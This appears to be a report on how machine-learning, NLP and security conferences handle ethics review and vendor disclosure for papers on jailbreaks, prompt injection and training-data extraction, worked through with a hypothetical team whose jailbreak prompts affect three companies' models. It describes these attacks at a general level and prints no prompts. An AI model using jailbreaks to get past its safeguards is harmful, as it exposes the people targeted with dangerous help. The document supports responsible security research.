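The NeurIPS checklist doesn't require authors to release code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for omitting it, unless the code is central to the contribution. Authors must still offer "some reasonable avenue" for reproducing the work. For closed models, the checklist allows access to be limited to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. By analogy, a team could describe its method in the paper and give the exact prompts only to researchers whose identity it has verified.

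Publishing an attack on a deployed model in full doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce it. Once the vendor blocks the attack, the published prompts stop working, and later readers can't tell whether they ever worked. Saved outputs and a full record of the tests are often better evidence, and the team can share most of this material without the prompts. Reviewers who insist on the prompts should be able to explain what they would learn from them.

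A separate clause prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, it could exclude much security research, since almost any account of an attack might help a criminal. The 2021 retrospective suggests a milder reading, because the chairs treated undisclosed attacks as something for authors to correct. The clause applies more clearly to a paper that prints working instructions for a serious crime, such as a jailbroken model's full answers about a weapon. Authors can usually prove that a jailbreak succeeded without printing those answers.

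The words "builds upon" also raise the question of how the team did its tests. Breaking a company's usage policy is usually a contract issue, but a prompt injection test that reads a stranger's email could be a crime. The code advises authors to learn the law in their region and suggests law school clinics for help. A team can avoid most of this legal risk by testing only its own accounts and planted data.

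### Releasing attack prompts as a benchmark

Authors have much less freedom to withhold prompts if the prompts are the paper's contribution. A collection of jailbreak prompts can serve as a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for comparing models' safeguards. NeurIPS handles such work in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which also welcomes red-teaming studies, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

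The track's call for papers (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to make datasets available to reviewers at submission, without a personal request. If the main contribution is a benchmark suite or another reusable tool, the code must be available too. Everything must be public by the deadline for the final version of the paper, or the authors may lose their place in the proceedings. The ADVERSA preprint offers prompts to researchers on request, which would not meet these rules.

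According to the hosting guidelines from NeurIPS (2026), authors can still keep the prompts private during review by using Harvard Dataverse or Kaggle, which can provide a private link for reviewers. The guidelines require authors who use Hugging Face or OpenML to make the dataset public when they submit, so a team that chose Hugging Face would have published its attack prompts on 6 May, more than four months before the decision.

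The track's FAQ explains two ways to hold something back after acceptance (NeurIPS, 2026). One is gated access, where users must meet certain conditions before they can download the data. NeurIPS allows it only if it is necessary for the public good and runs through an established procedure that is open to a large part of the public, gives quick access and will last for many years. PhysioNet, which shares sensitive medical data with people who have learned how to handle it, is the example to follow. NeurIPS calls gating an exceptional measure and may reject papers that misuse it.

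An attack benchmark could plausibly meet the public-good condition. Under the track's reviewing guidelines, reviewers should flag, for example, a paper whose child-safety dataset seems to lack proper gated access. The requirement for an established procedure is harder to meet, because a small university team can't easily promise to check applications for access quickly for years. A shared service for security datasets would solve this, and NeurIPS or one of the hosting sites would be well placed to run it.

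NeurIPS also lets authors keep a private hold-out set, a portion of the data that they never release. Its example is authors who want to keep test questions out of models' training data. A hold-out set could also contain prompts that still work against a deployed model, but the public portion must be the paper's main contribution. A paper whose most important prompts are all private would probably not qualify.

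Authors submit datasets to NeurIPS in final form in May, and the conference may remove a paper if later changes to the data invalidate the reviews. Suppose a vendor promises a fix in June but has not delivered it by October. If the authors cut the prompts that exploit the unfixed flaw, they risk having the paper removed. If they keep them, they publish a working attack. It is safer to divide the prompts into public and private sets before submission.

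The track also requires a machine-readable description of each dataset in a format called Croissant. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that this file must now include information on responsible use. Authors describe the dataset's limits, biases, intended uses and effects on society, including the risk of misuse and what they have done to reduce it. The file is the natural place for a team publishing an attack benchmark to record which vendors it notified and when.

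If an AI system wrote some of the data, one of the new fields requires authors to document either the prompts they gave it or the system they used. A team that used a language model to write jailbreaks could reveal its whole method by listing the prompts, while naming the system would reveal much less.

In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 11% of submissions to the datasets track for ethics review, compared with 3.2% in the main track.

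### ICLR, ICML and public posting on OpenReview

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML all manage their reviewing on the website OpenReview, but they make its pages public at different times, which can determine whether an embargo holds.

NeurIPS keeps submissions confidential during review. After decisions are made, it publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the discussion with the authors. Authors whose papers are rejected have two weeks to choose whether to make theirs public. An embargo can therefore last through review if nobody leaks the paper.

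A working prompt that authors paste into the discussion to convince a doubtful reviewer becomes public if the paper is accepted. NeurIPS lets authors send the area chair an anonymous link to code when reviewers ask for it, which is a better way to share sensitive material.

A reviewer may also work for the company whose model the paper attacks, because the conflict-of-interest rules at NeurIPS concern reviewers' ties to the authors. The confidentiality rules forbid that reviewer from warning colleagues, which is another reason to notify the company before submitting.

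The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has long reviewed papers publicly. It posts anonymous submissions on OpenReview soon after the deadline, and rejected papers normally stay there. Anonymity doesn't protect the vendor, because the attack is public even though the authors' names are hidden. A team that wants to give vendors 90 days' notice has to report the attack about three months before submitting, or leave the sensitive details out of the submission.

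Rejection does little to protect anyone at a conference that makes submissions public before deciding on them. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 27.4% of them. An attack paper among the submissions it did not accept would still have become public, and an ethics reviewer's objection would probably have come too late.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a policy closer to that of NeurIPS. It keeps submissions private during review and makes the pages of accepted papers public afterwards. Conferences revise these policies from year to year, so authors with an embargo should read the current call for papers before uploading anything.

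ICML has in recent years asked authors to include a statement on the wider impact of their work, while ICLR has a code of broad principles, such as avoiding harm and being honest. *Ethics* (2026), the code of the European conference ECML PKDD, is modelled on ICLR's and traces its origins to general codes for researchers and computing professionals. A duty to avoid harm clearly covers the reckless release of an attack, but reviewers have to decide for themselves what it implies when a vendor has had 60 days and wants 30 more. The NeurIPS clause has gaps, but it does direct authors to the system's owner.

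### The example paper at NeurIPS

If the example team had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 on 6 May and notified companies A, B and C the same day, its 90-day period would have ended on 4 August, one day after the discussion with reviewers closed. The team would have had to defend its disclosure before knowing how the companies would respond. If it had sent the reports on 6 April instead, the period would have ended on 5 July, the day before ethics review began, and the team could have told reviewers in its reply what each company had done.

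The rules require the team to complete the checklist, remove its members' names from the paper and from any emails included as evidence, and provide some way to check the 60% success rate. The team should also follow company A's disclosure procedure, because it covers jailbreaks. The team can submit to the main track without releasing the prompts.

Reviewers would have to judge the rest. They might accept a report to B's ordinary security contact, or ask why the team refused B's official bounty. The team could best answer by explaining that the NDA could have blocked the paper and proving that B received the details anyway. For C, an unanswered email and a report through CERT/CC should satisfy most reviewers, but another committee might want the team to withhold every prompt that still works on C's model. The team could offer to do this in the submission.

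Quite possibly nobody would flag the paper. If someone did, judging by past years, the ethics reviewers would probably ask the team to describe its disclosure more fully or limit what it releases, and the paper would pass ethics review if the team agreed. A team that had told none of the companies would have a weaker case, but it could still notify them during the review and say so in its reply.

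The choice of track could matter more than any of this. In the main track, the team can describe its family of prompts and keep the wording private. If it presents the prompts as a benchmark, it must either publish most of them, including any in the public set that C has not blocked, or find an established gatekeeper. The team must choose before the May deadline because NeurIPS does not let authors switch tracks after they submit.

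## Ethics review at ACL conferences

ACL has a more precise disclosure rule than NeurIPS. Authors who find a new attack must try to tell the developers at least 30 days before making it public. But the rule is in a policy on publication ethics and does not appear in the guidelines or checklist that ACL's reviewers use.

### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 25 April 2025. While it was still a proposal, ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025) described its aim as balancing transparency against the duty to let developers fix a weakness before the public learns of it.

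As Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka (2024), in *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*, set it out, the rule covers any paper that uses "a specific and previously unpublished adversarial technique" to elicit a harm. A model that misbehaves without such a technique is outside its scope. Authors of a covered paper must:

- try to contact the developers and give them "a reasonable but limited amount of time" to fix the problem and warn their users
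- wait at least 30 days between that notice and the first publication anywhere, including a preprint
- record whom they contacted, how and on what dates, and when anyone replied.

This wording avoids several problems with the NeurIPS clause. ACL only requires authors to try to contact the company, so the company cannot block a paper by ignoring them. Authors don't have to follow the company's own procedure, so they can comply without signing an NDA. Because the rule covers any technique that makes a model behave in an unintended and potentially harmful way, it applies to jailbreaks even if the company does not consider them vulnerabilities.

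Under a separate provision of the same policy, authors who need someone else's consent to disclose their material must get it before they submit. A researcher who has already signed an NDA to join a bounty may therefore need the company's permission before any ACL reviewer can read the paper.

Thirty days is probably enough for a jailbreak that a new filter can block, as Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 suggests. It is less likely to be enough for training data extraction, which in the book-extraction study still worked on some systems after 90 days. Authors can wait longer than the 30-day minimum.

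The waiting period can run during peer review, so authors who have not yet published can notify the vendor on the day they submit. If they have already posted a preprint without warning anyone, they have broken the rule and cannot undo it. Pranav and colleagues found that many ACL papers are public before submission, so reviewers often cannot prevent this.

The biggest gap is the exemption for published techniques. If a team finds that a jailbreak from an old paper works on a new model, ACL does not require the team to tell the vendor, who may not know. It is also unclear what counts as a technique. The ADVERSA author's reason for notifying nobody was that the strategies were already known. That would be a good defence at ACL only if "technique" means the strategy rather than the particular prompts.

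### Enforcing the rule

Authors can easily miss the rule because the ACL Rolling Review call for papers refers them to the publication ethics policy for guidance on authorship and text reuse, but not on disclosure. The *Author Guidelines* for the student research workshop at IJCNLP-AACL 2025, an Asia-Pacific conference, are an exception. They explicitly mention jailbreaks and direct authors to put the disclosure record in the paper's ethics section. They are also stricter than ACL's policy, because authors must contact developers before submitting.

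If a paper breaks the rule and nobody notices during review, someone can complain to ACL's publication ethics committee. *Process for ACL Publication Ethics Review* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) describes the procedure. The committee's chairs first decide whether the complaint has merit. The offending paper's authors then have two weeks to respond, at least three committee members examine the evidence, and the authors can rebut a provisional decision. ACL's executive committee votes on any sanctions, which range from a reprimand or a compulsory revision to removal of the paper and a ban on submissions for one to five years.

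These penalties may deter authors, but they come too late to protect users from an attack that is already public.

ACL has enforced other parts of the same policy before publication. During final checks for its 2026 conference, it rejected more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. An automated system flagged suspicious references, and human experts checked each one. The chairs could check accepted attack papers for disclosure records in much the same way. Anyone could check the dates, but the chairs would need an expert to decide whether a technique was new.

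### From flag to decision

ACL Rolling Review runs in cycles of about two months and assigns each paper three reviewers and an area chair. The authors can then submit the paper and its reviews to a conference such as ACL, EMNLP or EACL, whose programme chairs decide whether to accept it.

Ethics review runs alongside the technical review. Authors complete a checklist when they submit. The area chair then does a separate set of initial checks, including whether the paper needs an in-depth ethics review. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), a chair who says yes must give a reason. Technical reviewers can also flag a paper later, after reading it in more detail.

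Flagged papers go to the ethics chairs, who decide whether each one deserves a full review. For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of 48 hours for this decision. In the past, about 4% of all submissions have gone to a full ethics review, according to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*. One ethics reviewer per paper is enough under those recommendations, although the 2025 chairs aimed for two. The recommendations also suggest choosing a reviewer from a different country than the authors, in case the reviewer's government or employer applies pressure.

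The ethics reviewer describes each problem in terms of ACL's code of ethics and suggests how the authors could fix it. The programme chairs can then accept the paper, accept it on condition of certain changes, or reject it. Technical reviewers and area chairs can also recommend rejection on ethical grounds without waiting for the ethics committee. In 2021 an area chair rejected a paper this way, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand.

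In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) report that a "huge majority" of papers flagged for ethics review came with no reason, or with an entry such as "None". They also warn reviewers not to flag a paper just because it deals with a sensitive topic or lacks an ethics section.

A reviewer worried about a jailbreak paper therefore has to name a specific problem, such as printed prompts that still work on a deployed model. Failure to notify the vendor should also qualify, because it may breach ACL policy. The flagging guidelines do not list this failure, but they were published more than a year before the 30-day rule.

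### Harm "outside the current norms"

Ethics reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", which ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. The guidelines add that norms evolve.

This test lets volunteers concentrate on unusual papers and prevents any single ethics reviewer from reopening the question of whether researchers should study jailbreaks at all. It also suits an international society. The guidelines tell reviewers not to rely on a particular country's laws, since the authors may live elsewhere.

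Jailbreak papers are now common, so a new one will usually look normal to reviewers who compare it with those already in print, even if it could do as much damage as the first. If most authors print their prompts, that becomes normal too, and careless practice could become acceptable simply because it is widespread.

Models are also becoming more capable, so a familiar jailbreak may pose a much greater risk than it did a few years ago. One that once produced an insulting poem might now produce working code for a cyberattack.

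Reviewers can avoid much of this by applying the definition as written. It refers to a risk of harm outside the norms, not to an unusual kind of paper, so a familiar method that gets dangerous help from a widely used model can still meet it.

Reviewers can also distinguish what researchers usually do from what researchers think is right. The guidelines support this by telling a reviewer who cannot connect a problem to the code of ethics to ask whether the community agrees that it is a problem. For disclosure, the answer is much clearer because the 30-day rule makes notification ACL's standard. A team that publishes a new attack without telling the vendor violates that standard, even if many other teams do the same.

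### The code of ethics

ACL has adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a larger society for computing professionals. Three of its principles matter most for attack papers.

The reviewing guidelines apply the principle "avoid harm" to authors who do not consider how their data, code or other results could hurt people. This gives a reviewer good grounds for asking a team to withhold working prompts. One sample review in the guidelines goes further. It concerns a system that could expose people's sexual orientation, and the reviewer concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code.

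Another principle allows access to computing resources only with authorisation "or when compelled by the public good". Jailbreaking a commercial model usually breaks its usage policy, so authors may have to rely on the public-good exception. Their claim is stronger if they reported what they found and stayed out of other people's accounts. Another sample review in the guidelines criticises authors who used false information to get into a website and then released its users' private data.

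The third principle, that systems should be "robustly and usably secure", applies mainly to the people who build them. Researchers can cite it in an attack paper to explain why they tested a product. It could also count against a paper that presents a nearly finished email assistant without addressing prompt injection.

These principles include no explicit duty to tell a vendor about an attack. A reviewer could infer one from the principle of avoiding harm, but citing the 30-day rule is simpler.

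### How many papers ACL rejects on ethical grounds

ACL asks its ethics chairs to record their caseloads so that later chairs know how much work to expect. These figures come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
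| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The figures cover every kind of ethical issue, from underpaid annotators to privacy, and ACL does not count attack papers separately. An author therefore cannot use them to judge how an attack paper is likely to fare.

Across the two ACL conferences, the chairs rejected only about one in 15 of the papers that received a full ethics review. Of the 154 papers reviewed in 2025, 24 had no real problem and 68 had only minor ones.

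The chairs also seem to have sorted flagged papers quite differently from year to year. They sent 14% to a full review in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Flags fell by a third between those years, perhaps because Alikhani and Prabhakaran's advice discouraged careless ones, though the table doesn't show the cause.

The zeros for EACL 2026 are somewhat uncertain. The ethics chair noted that the programme chairs had reported no conditional acceptances, but some area chairs may have used the ethics reviews in their own decisions.

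### What authors write in their checklists

Since EMNLP 2025, ACL has published the completed checklist of each accepted paper as an appendix. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) gives transparency as the main reason and adds that authors may think more carefully if they know others will read their answers.

Of the 23 questions in the full checklist, the most relevant to attacks is whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. ACL Rolling Review's guidance on this question lists adversarial attacks and model stealing as examples of risks, and suggests remedies such as controlled release and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". Authors can answer no without being rejected for it, as long as they explain why. Misleading answers can get a paper rejected without a full review. As at NeurIPS, no question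 covers whether the authors notified a vendor.

An acceptable answer on the *Responsible NLP Checklist* can reveal little. For example, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), published in the *Findings* of ACL 2026, a companion volume to the main proceedings, tests how well filters stop known jailbreaks, using 417 harmful and 417 harmless prompts from existing benchmarks. In the paper's checklist, Xin, Chen and colleagues answered yes to the question about risks and explained that the paper has a content warning below its title and discusses risks in its section on ethical considerations.

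That is a proper answer, and the 30-day rule probably did not apply because the attacks were already public. But a team with a new jailbreak could give the same answer without having disclosed it to anyone.

The content warning also doesn't protect people who might be harmed if someone used the attack. It only protects readers who might find the text upsetting. ACL's policy on harmful content has a similar emphasis. It lets authors include such material if it is legal in the United States, relevant and helpful to the explanation, and if they handle it carefully and put a warning before it. A warning is useful for hate speech but doesn't make weapon instructions any safer. The requirement that the material help the explanation is more useful for jailbreaks, because a model's full answer seldom helps explain anything.

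The ACL 2026 form was shorter than the full checklist. It left out the questions about an artifact's terms of use and intended use, which would have been an obvious place to explain any limits on an attack paper's prompts and code.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 53% of authors did not report discussing risks. Jinnath and Zhao regard this as dismissing the question, which is a little harsh, because a paper on grammar, for instance, may have few risks worth discussing. Of the authors who were supposed to explain their answer, 17.1% answered no and gave no explanation, which is harder to excuse.

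Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors answered yes when asked whether they had discussed risks, but cited a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao do not report results for attack papers separately, so authors who write about jailbreaks may do better or worse than average.

They recommend a minimum word count for explanations, which would eliminate blank answers but might just produce longer excuses. A direct question about whether and when the authors notified the developers would be harder to evade, and most authors could answer it in a few seconds.

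### An earlier checklist for dual use

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) tried to make ACL's checklist more specific about misuse. They first surveyed language researchers and practitioners between April and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse of their work, 31.8% said they did nothing.

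The sample was small and mostly from Europe and North America, and people interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey. If so, actual concern was lower than the results suggest. But at least one participant was unsympathetic and wrote, "Please don't ruin science."

Kaffee and colleagues then proposed eight questions. The first asks whether the authors stated the intended use of what they created. Four ask whether anyone could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. The last three ask whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, had ethics training that covered misuse, and had an ethics board review the work for dual use.

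The four questions about possible harms do not work well for attack papers, because the authors would have to answer yes to nearly all of them. A universal jailbreak could help someone write propaganda, plan surveillance or harass a minority. A team that withheld its prompts could also give the same four answers as a team that published them and so gave readers a working tool.

The questions on prevention distinguish the two teams better, but they concern the authors' own institutions. A team could have excellent training and its ethics board's approval without having warned the company whose model it attacked.

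Kaffee and colleagues intended the list of eight questions as a starting point for discussion, and it could still be useful for most language research. A researcher building a tool to analyse social media posts may never have considered surveillance, but someone who sets out to break a model's safeguards already knows that the result can be misused. ACL Rolling Review did not add the questions to its checklist. Its guidance on the general question about risks covers dual use, and the full checklist has a separate question about intended use.

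### The example paper at ACL

Suppose the example team submits to ACL Rolling Review and notifies companies A, B and C on the same day. ACL would allow a preprint after 30 days, but the team has proposed publishing after 90 days and should keep to that date. The reviewing cycle will end after about two months, so the team can safely commit to posting no preprint under its members' names until the area chair's summary arrives. ACL gives papers with this commitment priority in borderline decisions, so the longer embargo could help the team.

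The team's disclosure record might look like this by the end of the cycle:

| Company | Contact | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0, reporting form | Day 2, acknowledged; day 14, fixed |
| B | Day 0, security email address | Day 5, referred the team to the bounty |
| C | Day 0, safety email address; day 14, through CERT/CC | None |

This would satisfy the 30-day rule for all three companies, even though C never replied and the team declined B's bounty.

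The disclosure record will contain no company replies on the day of submission. The team could notify the companies a month earlier to give reviewers more to read, or add the replies when it answers the reviews. In either case, it must leave its members' names out of the record.

A family of jailbreak prompts is no longer unusual, so the area chair may well not flag the paper. If the chair does flag it, the most likely reason is that it prints prompts that still work on C's model. An ethics reviewer could then cite the principle of avoiding harm and recommend acceptance on condition that the team removes those prompts.

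The team should also be careful about promising to release data or code, because ACL's policy requires authors who make that promise to keep it by the time of publication. If the team promises every prompt to win over a doubtful reviewer, and C has still not fixed its model when the proceedings appear, the team will have to break its promise or publish a working attack. It could instead promise only the prompts that all three companies have blocked.

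## Ethics review and disclosure rules at security conferences

Security researchers have reported flaws to vendors for decades, but their four leading conferences still have different rules about when authors must do so. These are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). USENIX Security has also changed its ethics requirements in each of its last three editions.

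### The Menlo Report

In the 2000s, none of the four conferences had a written ethics rule. Programme committees were small enough to discuss every paper in one room, and members raised any concerns there. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) reconstruct this history in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, using 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 security researchers, half of them senior.

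One early dispute concerned botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Researchers disagreed about whether they could infiltrate a botnet in order to study it. Their debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a guide to the ethics of computing research that adapts an older report on medical research. It has four principles:

- Respect for persons covers informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people.
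- Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits.
- Justice concerns fairness in who bears the risks and who gains.
- Respect for law and public interest covers legal duties and openness about the research.

Medical research ethics mainly protects the people who take part in a study. The Menlo Report also considers people a study affects through a computer system. This makes it more useful for reviewing research on attacks against language models, because a typical jailbreak study has no human participants, but its results may harm other people if someone misuses them.

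The conferences adopted these ideas slowly. USENIX put a single sentence about ethics in its 2013 call for papers, NDSS followed in 2015, and the other two in 2017. The IEEE symposium was the first of the four to cite the Menlo Report, for its 2022 meeting. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees considered the report too tied to the problems of its time and not very "actionable". The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived it without a replacement, though the IEEE symposium and NDSS still recommend it to authors for 2027.

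### "Hypocrite Commits" and the first ethics committees

For its 2021 conference, the IEEE symposium accepted a paper that became known as "Hypocrite Commits". To test whether an outsider could slip vulnerabilities into an open-source project, researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking for their consent. The developers objected, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

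During peer review, the researchers followed advice to consult their institutional review board (IRB), the university body that approves research on people. The board decided that the study did not involve human subjects. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, take this as evidence that an IRB's decision may not be enough. They add that some boards decline to review vulnerability disclosures or lack the expertise to do so. A team with a new jailbreak may therefore get little help from its university, even if the jailbreak is dangerous.

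The IEEE symposium and USENIX set up research ethics committees in 2022. Nine of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the Linux study when explaining why ethics had become so important. One senior researcher thought the study was only "a catalyst" and that society had become more sensitive to ethical issues. The conferences' size also mattered, because submissions have more than doubled since 2020 and a committee can no longer discuss them all in one room.

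USENIX's first ethics committee had 15 experienced reviewers from different fields. NDSS now has a similar body, called an Ethics Review Board. CCS has no central committee and leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

### How a committee handles a paper

A technical reviewer first flags the paper on the review form. One or two members of the ethics committee then read it and ask the authors questions through HotCRP, the submission website, which keeps the authors anonymous. The committee makes a recommendation to the programme chairs. It can recommend rejection but cannot reject a paper itself.

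This process works well for a missing disclosure because the authors can still contact the vendor during review. Interviewees contrasted this with mistreatment of participants, which nobody can undo. One ethics committee chair still supported rejecting papers for failures such as missing disclosure if the call for papers had stated the requirement explicitly.

Committees see only the papers that reviewers flag, and a reviewer absorbed in the technical details may miss an ethical problem. One interviewee suggested checking a random sample as well. Committees also examine research after it is finished. A service that researchers could once consult earlier closed for lack of interest. The four conferences do not always agree, and one interviewee had seen one of them reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

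Chairs sometimes publish a disputed paper with a statement on its first page, as they did with Encore, a 2015 study of internet censorship that could make unsuspecting people's browsers contact blocked websites. Some interviewees liked this openness, while others thought it set a bad precedent and noted that the preprint circulates without the statement. A statement would be a poor remedy for a paper that prints working attack prompts, since readers could still use the prompts.

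### When authors must tell the vendor

Koch and colleagues examined the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. Most had no specific disclosure requirement. CCS first mentioned disclosure in 2026, the same year IEEE EuroS&P stopped mentioning it.

Many researchers disclose anyway, including the teams behind 16 of the 23 security papers in Koch and colleagues' sample. One of these papers appeared at CCS in 2022, when the conference's call for papers had no disclosure rule. It describes a flaw in many small apps that run inside a larger one. The researchers reported the flaw to Tencent, the company behind the platform, without contacting each developer. A team whose prompt injection works on dozens of assistants built on the same language model could similarly start by reporting it to the model's vendor.

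Six papers in the sample reported no disclosure, and two of those gave a reason. In one case, the newest version of the software had already fixed the flaws. In the other, the affected programs ran on a blockchain whose anonymity hid their owners.

The current rules differ both in what authors must write and in when they must act:

| Conference | Ethics section | Telling the vendor |
|---|---|---|
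| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | On discovery, unless the authors justify a delay |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Encouraged | No separate rule; authors encouraged to consult the 2026 guidelines |
| IEEE symposium 2027 | Form field for every paper; section in accepted papers | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Follows the USENIX 2026 policy |
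| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Report or plan for "potentially high-impact" flaws |

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the firmest disclosure deadline. It strongly recommends that authors notify vendors before submission. Those who have not must explain why and describe their plan for doing so, then notify vendors before the deadline for their rebuttal to reviewers. The chairs grant extensions only in exceptional situations. Because the symposium has no conditional acceptances, reviewers can treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject.

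The symposium had the same rule for 2026. According to that year's call, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, authors in the second cycle had to submit papers by 13 November 2025, reply to reviewers by 17 February 2026 and send final versions by 17 April. A team that notified the vendor on the last permitted day, 17 February, would have done so 96 days after submitting and 59 days before the final version was due. That is more notice than ACL's minimum of 30 days, but the IEEE symposium, unlike ACL, does not require a wait before posting a preprint.

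In its 2026 *Announcement and Call for Papers*, USENIX expects authors to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, because somebody else may find the flaw independently and silence therefore also puts people at risk. Authors who want to wait must argue that the delay benefits users or the public. The chairs may reject a paper if its authors submit it without having told the vendor and have no convincing argument for the delay. For flaws that affect many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

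The NDSS Symposium asks for much less. If a flaw could have a high impact, authors should report their disclosure or at least discuss a plan for it. They could submit a paper in August and promise to write to the vendor in November, although the board or the chairs might object.

None of these rules explicitly mentions jailbreaks. The IEEE rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which is broad enough to include them. USENIX invites papers on jailbreaks in the same document as its disclosure rule, so authors would struggle to argue that the rule did not apply. At NDSS, a team could more easily claim that its jailbreak was not a high-impact vulnerability.

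For papers on machine learning security, ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* asks authors to show that their attack works across different models, and rules out collections of "trial-and-error probes". This should discourage papers that consist of a few lucky prompts, but it also favours attacks that affect several companies, and those are harder to disclose.

### What authors reported in 2024

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, the year before USENIX made an ethics section compulsory. They recorded whether each paper mentioned ethics, whether it had a separate ethics section, and whether it mentioned responsible or vulnerability disclosure. They also looked for considerations that matched the Menlo principles.

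Authors differed widely in how much they reported. Those who discussed ethics focused on approval from an IRB or similar board, the protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure, and said little about whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Readers of an attack paper that follows this pattern learn that the vendor received a report, but not why the authors thought it was safe to publish what they did.

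Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers, including reviewers, ethics committee members and programme chairs. They found that the interviewees strongly wanted to do ethical research but were inconsistent in the values they considered and the decisions they reached.

Hantke and colleagues' keyword search roughly indicates how many papers discussed ethics at all that year. Ethics-related terms appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences, ranging from 16.5% at CCS to 28.3% at USENIX. These terms were almost absent until the late 2000s. Part of the increase may come from growth in fields that study people, where authors have long discussed ethics.

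### USENIX's mandatory ethics section

For 2025, USENIX became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. The chairs rejected more than 20% of papers in the first reviewing cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Many authors had overlooked the new requirement, so the rejection rate is very little evidence of how ethical their research was.

USENIX's 2025 guidelines already contained the rule about disclosing on discovery. They gave authors some freedom in how to analyse the ethics of their work, and a paper with no disclosure could receive a request for revisions instead of a rejection.

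The 2026 edition was stricter. Authors had to write an appendix of up to one page under the exact title "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs could reject a paper without review if it was missing, inadequate or misnamed. By default, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis with four parts:

1. Authors identify everyone the research could affect, including companies, society at large and the research team.
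2. They describe the possible effects on each, both from doing the research and from publishing it.
3. They explain what they did to reduce the harms, and which harms remain.
4. They justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

This format suits an attack paper quite well. A team with a jailbreak would have to consider the vendor, the people a criminal might target with the model's help, and its own junior members, who may have to read hundreds of disturbing answers. It would also have to defend publication as a separate choice. USENIX reminds authors that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical option.

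USENIX also warned authors not to assume that a procedure is acceptable because earlier papers used it. Knowledge and technology change, so an experiment that once did more good than harm may no longer do so. This avoids the main weakness of ACL's test, which is based on whether harm falls outside current norms.

The 2026 guidelines also cover experiments on live services, including interfaces to models that are not public. Authors should consider the cost to the provider and the effect on its other customers, and reduce the scale of the experiment if they can. USENIX also became more lenient about breaking a provider's terms of service, which authors had to justify in the paper in 2025. Under the 2026 guidelines, they must still weigh the risks and conclude that the violation is appropriate, but they can leave some or all of the explanation out of the paper. This protects researchers who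 fear a company will use their paper against them.

For 2027, USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix but strongly encourages one. It expects established research approaches to usually need little analysis, which leaves authors and reviewers more time for work with new or substantial risks. The chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, and reviewers can ask for more information. The preliminary call does not repeat the disclosure rule. CCS 2026 adopted USENIX's 2026 policy, so it has a clearer disclosure rule than USENIX now does.

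### Arguments over the mandate

More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One recalled thinking more about ethics for USENIX 2025 than for any other conference. Supporters said the sections give junior researchers examples to learn from. They also said the sections take little effort, since a paper with no ethical issues needs only a sentence or two. The section did not count towards the page limit.

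Their best argument is that the worst problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to their work. An optional section does not help them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) similarly suggests that authors may discuss ethics poorly because they are unaware of their work's ethical implications.

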